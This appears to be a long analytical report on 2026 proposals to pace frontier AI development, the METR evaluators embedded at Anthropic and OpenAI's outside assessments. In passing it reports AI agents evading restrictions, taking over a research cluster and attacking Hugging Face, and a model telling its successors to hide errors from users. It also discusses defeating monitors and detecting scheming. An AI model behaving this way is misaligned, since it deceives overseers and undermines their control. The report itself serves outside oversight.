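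Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given safety concerns. This may have been a small concession. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker measure than Amodei proposed. Researchers could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, as they did with Mythos, so it would do little about the acceleration that worried Amodei. Anthropic was also buying data-centre capacity from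 Musk at the time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so they may not have supported the whole plan. Altman's promise about evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to check whether he kept it.

The governments needed for the later steps were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. So in September, companies could take only the first step without persuading a government to change its position.

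### The argument for starting with evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. His reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier companies will not hold back for long if they have to take their rivals' restraint on trust.
2. Much of the evidence about what a company is doing, and how safely, lies in its training and internal use of models.
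3. Outsiders working inside the company with employee-like access can find this evidence and report it.
4. One company can let them in without waiting for its rivals.
5. Therefore, a company that wants a joint slowdown should start by admitting embedded evaluators.

**Premise 1** fits what both the staff and Anthropic have said about competition, but it is not true of every slowdown. Holland & Knight reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed development more broadly and stopped work on its next model, Astra, for a time. A company may well slow down alone for a while when its own systems have just gone wrong. The premise is more plausible for a slowdown of a year or two, which would give rivals time to take the lead.

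Checks on rivals also help only if they cover the right companies and those companies' competitors believe the results. In the earlier simple two-company model, the chance of detecting a cheat had to be greater than one in three. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could increase that chance for those two companies, but would reveal nothing about a Chinese developer or an American one that kept them out.

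**Premise 2** has the strongest evidence, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack. Some evidence reaches the public by other routes. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions. Nolan reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this until researchers found it, which they could do because the agents had left traces on a public website. Outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering that the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, or working out how training had produced such behaviour.

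**Premise 3** is less secure. Amodei makes a good case that outside evaluators would add something. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". He also promised them the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

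But evaluators may still miss evidence they have access to. OpenAI employees saw agents leaving each other messages in May, but the company did not grasp the problem until July. Anthropic let in six METR employees in October, or roughly one evaluator for every 900 employees, based on LinkedIn's July figure for Anthropic's staff. The evaluators may also not get everything they need. Zvi concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

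In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators would stay independent even with perfect access. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Matching those salaries would be expensive, and he expects the money to come from funders who are themselves invested in Anthropic. This is a prediction, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired does have a reason to write a favorable report. The premise still holds in a weaker form. Embedded evaluators can probably find and report important things that the public would otherwise miss, but they may not find everything.

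**Premise 4** is true, and it is the proposal's main practical advantage. Holland & Knight points out that admitting evaluators requires no coordination with competitors, so it avoids the legal problems of agreeing with them to slow down. But a company can also end the arrangement on its own, and Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

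The premises support starting with evaluators, particularly since the other steps were blocked. They do not establish that a joint slowdown will follow.

### What the first step leaves undone

Evaluators do not slow development by themselves. A company could give them excellent access, follow all its safety policies and still develop AI as fast as possible. For example, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled gave the public valuable information about the speed of development, but did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

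The evaluators also cannot stop a dangerous project, because none of the tasks Amodei gives them includes the power to block a training run. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

A critical report could still influence employees, investors or legislators. Its effect would depend on whether they acted on it, and on whether the company's pledge was specific enough for the evaluators to say the company had broken it. To address the evaluators' lack of authority, Amodei proposes that governments require embedded evaluators and add rules that keep capabilities in balance with safety. This would make the evaluators part of an enforcement system, but it is well beyond what Anthropic can do alone.

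### Objections to slowing down this way

Many critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and Karpf, who thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, says he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Il Foglio calls the plan a way of raising rivals' costs, since a restriction that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage if the government imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative warns of a cartel of large companies that can afford to comply with regulations that smaller challengers cannot.

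Infobae's *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, says that Amodei's arguments have changed with the political climate. In January he warned that regulations could backfire and quickly become outdated, but in June he was "grateful" when the Trump administration asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for approval. Anthropic replied that it still strongly favoured regulation and was regulating itself because there was none.

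Alberto defends Amodei's sincerity, noting that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he could influence it. Amodei has pointed to his own costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that such choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

A rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public, so a commercial motive would not make the plan wrong. The cartel objection also depends on how governments draft the rules. Requirements that apply only near the frontier would spare most small companies, though they could make it harder for a new competitor to reach the frontier. Motive matters most while the promises are voluntary, because outsiders must then rely on the company's willingness to keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

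In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, models could not yet act coherently as agents or engage in serious deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

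Supporters of the 2023 letter can reply that it called for developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by independent experts. That work did not require a deceptive model to experiment on. In July 2026 more than a thousand insiders were still asking for the tools to coordinate a slowdown, which suggests that an earlier start would have been useful. Amodei's argument is stronger when applied to alignment research. A pause in 2023 would have delayed the models that researchers now learn from, so it might have postponed the problem by six months without making it much easier.

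Others think pacing is far too weak. Lifland, who wants an actual pause, does not believe that companies are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if they use AI to speed up the safety work. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, to find out how much of his objection to pausing is about China. If Amodei would support one, the two sides mainly disagree about what is politically possible. Otherwise, they disagree about whether companies can build superintelligent AI safely, and Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks they can.

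Slowing capabilities might also be the wrong priority. How fast AI changes society depends partly on how quickly people and organisations change their habits. If that pace matters more than what models can do, slowing capabilities by a year might do less good than strengthening the institutions that have to cope with AI.

This objection is most convincing for effects that depend on people adopting the technology, such as changes to jobs. Hospitals and law firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running inside the company that built them, so the attack did not depend on anyone else adopting them.

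## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei promised to let outside evaluators in, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment came from a separate project, in which Anthropic had much broader rights to remove information before publication.

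### The terms of the agreement

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms:

- The six evaluators have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) are off limits.
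- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices.
- Anthropic can require redactions, but only narrowly defined ones.
- METR can question a redaction in public, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could be as useful as the access to systems. For example, an outsider who read only formal reports would probably not have heard about the agents' messages that some OpenAI employees noticed in May.

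The most important limit is the one on architecture. A new design could, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, making it harder to monitor. Evaluators who cannot look at the design might notice the effect without learning the cause.

According to UA.News, Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data, privileged information and architecture from a report. If these are the only categories, the redaction right is fairly narrow, though much depends on what Anthropic counts as architecture. METR can tell readers if it considers a redaction unjustified, but the reported terms include no arbiter for such disagreements.

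Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication rights | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly | Nobody named |
| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier | METR |

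SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to be tactful in its review.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Reuters does not say which tier Faculty is in. Hugging Face was still in talks.

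### From reading reports to working inside

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for a year. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine the people who use or oversee it. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, answered its questions in writing and let it interview staff. METR noted that much of the evidence, including results from capability tests and a pilot alignment audit, was already in the public version.

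In March 2026 METR published a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version and other material. METR (2026) thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. METR had measured for itself how long a software task the model could complete, so it did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

In both reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR judged whether the evidence supported it. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument more easily than a missing fact. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discussed the risk from AI that automates research, and METR (2026) wrote in its May review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and pointed out that METR's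 own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Starting in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reports that the employee discovered several novel vulnerabilities. A review of Anthropic's documents could not have revealed vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about.

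The study of acceleration began in August and gave METR internal data on a question that Anthropic's reports had not answered to METR's satisfaction. The October agreement gave METR lasting access that did not depend on any one report or question.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published days before the METR announcement, cited two people familiar with the private talks who said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

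The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff might be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague were listening. The second rule could be damaging if it applied to whole organisations, since METR works with most of the leading American developers.

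Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, and the three tiers distinguish familiar evaluators from new ones, as the sources did. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Amodei's promise therefore clearly holds for METR, but may not hold for every outside evaluator. Anthropic said in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

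On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers in the industry allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the redactions, and METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope and limitations of its work. Reuters' account of the agreement does not mention private interviews or a deadline for publication. A long delay could be almost as damaging as a veto, because a company that took three months to agree on redactions might already be using its next model by the time the public read about the last one.

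The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна reported in *Контроль замість безпеки* that more than 200 other researchers had signed an open letter calling for similar safeguards: fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

### How METR measured the acceleration

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers had worked on the assessment at Anthropic for 11 weeks. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that this work began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them.

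METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to prevent more of it. Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past gains in efficiency and model strength, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning
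- measures of training compute and of spending on AI agents
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them
- counts of code written, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the company's leading experts on measuring acceleration, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help probably improved the work but made the analysis less independent.

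The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Such an index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before it).

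The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the roughly 1.7 in a document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models. The unreleased models also rule out the explanation that Anthropic made one big jump, with Mythos, and otherwise progressed at its old rate, which Zvi notes someone could argue from the public models alone.

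METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the benchmark result. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and an easily checked result) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which does not account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things. Most of the staff on the project, but not all, believe that the pace has roughly doubled, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary.

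METR says its estimate could be too high because benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimated acceleration. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, for example, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing.

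### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training compute. That points to better methods and data, which could come from more staff, better ideas or help from AI. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times its old level.

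Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered without much thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

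A twelvefold gain for individuals could coexist with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose researchers' own work takes up half of a project's time, and experiments that AI does not shorten take up the other half. If the researchers become 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its original time. The company's research would then go only about 1.8 times as fast.

Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon play a larger role. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

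Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Zvi, METR's analysis of the obstacles to further progress. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

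McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

His safety argument is serious, but it justifies withholding methods better than withholding measurements. Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly has a reason not to publish instructions for developing it faster. Rivals would learn little about how to achieve the same gain from a figure for how much faster research is going. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, so outsiders cannot tell how often Anthropic could have released a result while keeping the method secret.

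The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the benchmark trend behind the claim that the pace has roughly doubled. They have much less evidence for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, and they have to take almost entirely on trust the view that nothing is likely to stop it. These last two claims matter most for judging whether recursive self-improvement is under way. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

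METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, which makes METR's judgement harder to trust. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who thought that the report "is missing too much".

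Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it was premature to focus on having evaluators "verify" companies' claims. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. In her view, nobody can develop good safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

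The October agreement should allow fewer redactions than this. If Anthropic can remove only customer data, privileged information and architecture, it would struggle to justify removing an analysis of whether the company is running short of data or compute. The embedded team's first report will be a good test of this, since METR could tell readers if it thought Anthropic was interpreting the categories too broadly. None of the publications METR had listed by 5 November is described as the embedded team's work.

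### The August risk report

On 5 November, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the 186-page report, which covers February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. Its best tests had become too easy for its models, so they could no longer show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

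METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions again prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

The doubling METR reported does not by itself contradict Anthropic's August report. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, whereas METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. Anthropic also wrote its report before it had finished training all the models in METR's data. But METR's criticism is about the acceleration "that was occurring" at the time, so a later speedup alone cannot explain it. The quoted finding does not establish that Anthropic deliberately misled anyone.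 The company could have left relevant data out of the public version, or interpreted the data too cautiously.

This was the second time in six months that METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's account of automated research. An investor or legislator who relied on the August report alone would have underestimated how fast the company was progressing. The review is therefore some of the best evidence that outsiders with access to internal data can correct what a company tells the public.

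### Size, independence and power

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes the agreement but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replies that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

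Krell is right that six people cannot check everything, but METR's record shows that small teams can answer specific questions. Four people produced the estimate of acceleration, and one person found several holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A small team's findings are therefore worth taking seriously, but readers can conclude very little from its not mentioning a subject. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, also in Global Security Mag, argues that even limited access is useful, comparing it to seeing how a student reached their homework answers, which reveals more than the answers alone.

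METR may struggle to send more people even if Anthropic invites them. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was having trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Experts told Reuters they also worried about companies choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic picked METR for its top tier after a year of reviews, so it knew what kind of criticism to expect. Since some of that criticism was harsh, Anthropic did not pick an evaluator that always agreed with it. But other organisations may conclude from the three tiers that they have to earn the company's trust before they can publish freely. A government or other independent body could remove this incentive by choosing the evaluators itself.

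METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens to use in its research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all been partners. A fee would be easier to replace than access, because METR could find another donor but could not study a company's internal models without the company's consent. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Relying on donations does not fully resolve the problem either, given Karpf's concern that some of the likely funders have a stake in Anthropic.

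Working with several developers makes METR less dependent on any one of them and lets it compare their practices. But companies have more reason to worry about leaks when an evaluator also works with their rivals, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not obtain any sensitive information, but companies can still reasonably cite the incidents to justify some of the restrictions that evaluators dislike.

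METR also has no power to stop a training run, so Anthropic decides how to respond to METR's conclusions. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic declared that its policy's threshold for accelerated research had been met. It had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so the report was not necessarily the reason.

Congress, unlike METR, can subpoena Anthropic. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it do so, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. They could then question Anthropic about the evidence it redacted without revealing that evidence to the company's rivals.

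## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after METR's team moved into Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The November agreements offer much less access, giving each outside team a selection of material for studying one subject.

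Early signs pointed to a narrower programme. On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them. That delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company behaves.

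### What each organisation will do

Much of the work involves checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. An assessor can compare them to see when a behaviour first appeared.

| | Subject | Team and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and records, approved staff | Two reports, with OpenAI able to redact evidence |
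| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No figures reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, team size not given | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
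| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No figures reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities and design experiments within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR wrote in October that outside experimenters would ideally have about the same access to infrastructure and code, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

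OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not settled its scope. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot at the company in the summer of 2026.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests rather than its models, to find out how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can read models' unedited chains of thought. It can also request more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant these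 requests, but Transluce will publish its requests, any refusals and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI has to approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee is not an outside arbiter, but it will receive the full report without redactions.

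Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, has the least specific agreement. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help trace unwanted behaviour and suggest ways to improve alignment. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so they do little to inform the public.

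### Apollo's four claims

Before OpenAI announced its agreements, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need the same level of access as employees. Like METR, it warned that tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm during internal use. It added that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every place where it runs.

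Two days later, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo proposed that embedded evaluators study scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Because people use the term in several ways, Apollo narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

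Apollo thinks that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence in order to continue safely. Its team at OpenAI will test all four:

1. **Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo will have records of what models did during reinforcement learning, along with the available reasoning and the scores they received. If a model switched off a monitor and then got a high score, for example, training may have encouraged it to do the same again.
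2. **Strong tests do not elicit subversion.** These include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** This is about real work inside OpenAI rather than tests.
4. **Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** A model planning to undermine its controls would leave signs that OpenAI could find.

None of the claims is very reassuring without the others. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave. Records of ordinary internal use help with this, but if a model can plan subversion without leaving visible signs, a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the subversion. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, and OpenAI's own chief scientist has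 said that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable.

Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on tests, internal use and detectability. Both will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

### What Apollo can see and whom it can ask

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its access as "scoped". It can examine relevant code, datasets and training results and run its own queries on intermediate checkpoints, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI.

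OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, though Apollo might find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. Almost any document about how OpenAI trains a frontier model contains intellectual property, so OpenAI could usually cite a legitimate reason even if it had another motive.

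Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by NPR. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that Apollo must also go through OpenAI to follow up on confidential information.

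These rules could keep Apollo from learning about the kind of problem it is there to find. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a problem is unlikely to raise it with an outsider who then has to tell the company. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks during a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

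This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and because it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement than to an employee's informal remark. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a damaging statement that Apollo cannot check any other way.

### What Apollo can publish

Apollo writes its own conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

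A reader might learn that Apollo doubts one of the four claims without learning why. Other researchers could not then check Apollo's reasoning, just as they could not check much of METR's report on Anthropic. But they would know that evidence was missing, which is much better than reading an incomplete report that looks complete.

It also improves on some of OpenAI's earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post before publication. Apollo's terms do not give OpenAI that kind of approval over Apollo's conclusions.

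### How the terms compare with Altman's promise

Altman never defined "employee-like access", but he was responding to Amodei's proposal and said OpenAI would "do the same", so it is reasonable to measure the agreements against that proposal.

| | What Amodei proposed | What OpenAI agreed to in November |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Lasting access | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
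| Tools and documents | Mostly the same permissions as internal risk assessment teams | Material chosen for each assessment, without Slack, the company's internal messaging system |
| Staff | Access comparable to a colleague's | Approved employees only, for Apollo and Transluce |
| Subject | Safety practices, commitments, incidents, training and finished models | An agreed subject for each organisation |
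| Publication | No editorial control by the company | Assessors' own conclusions, with redactions and a ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models |

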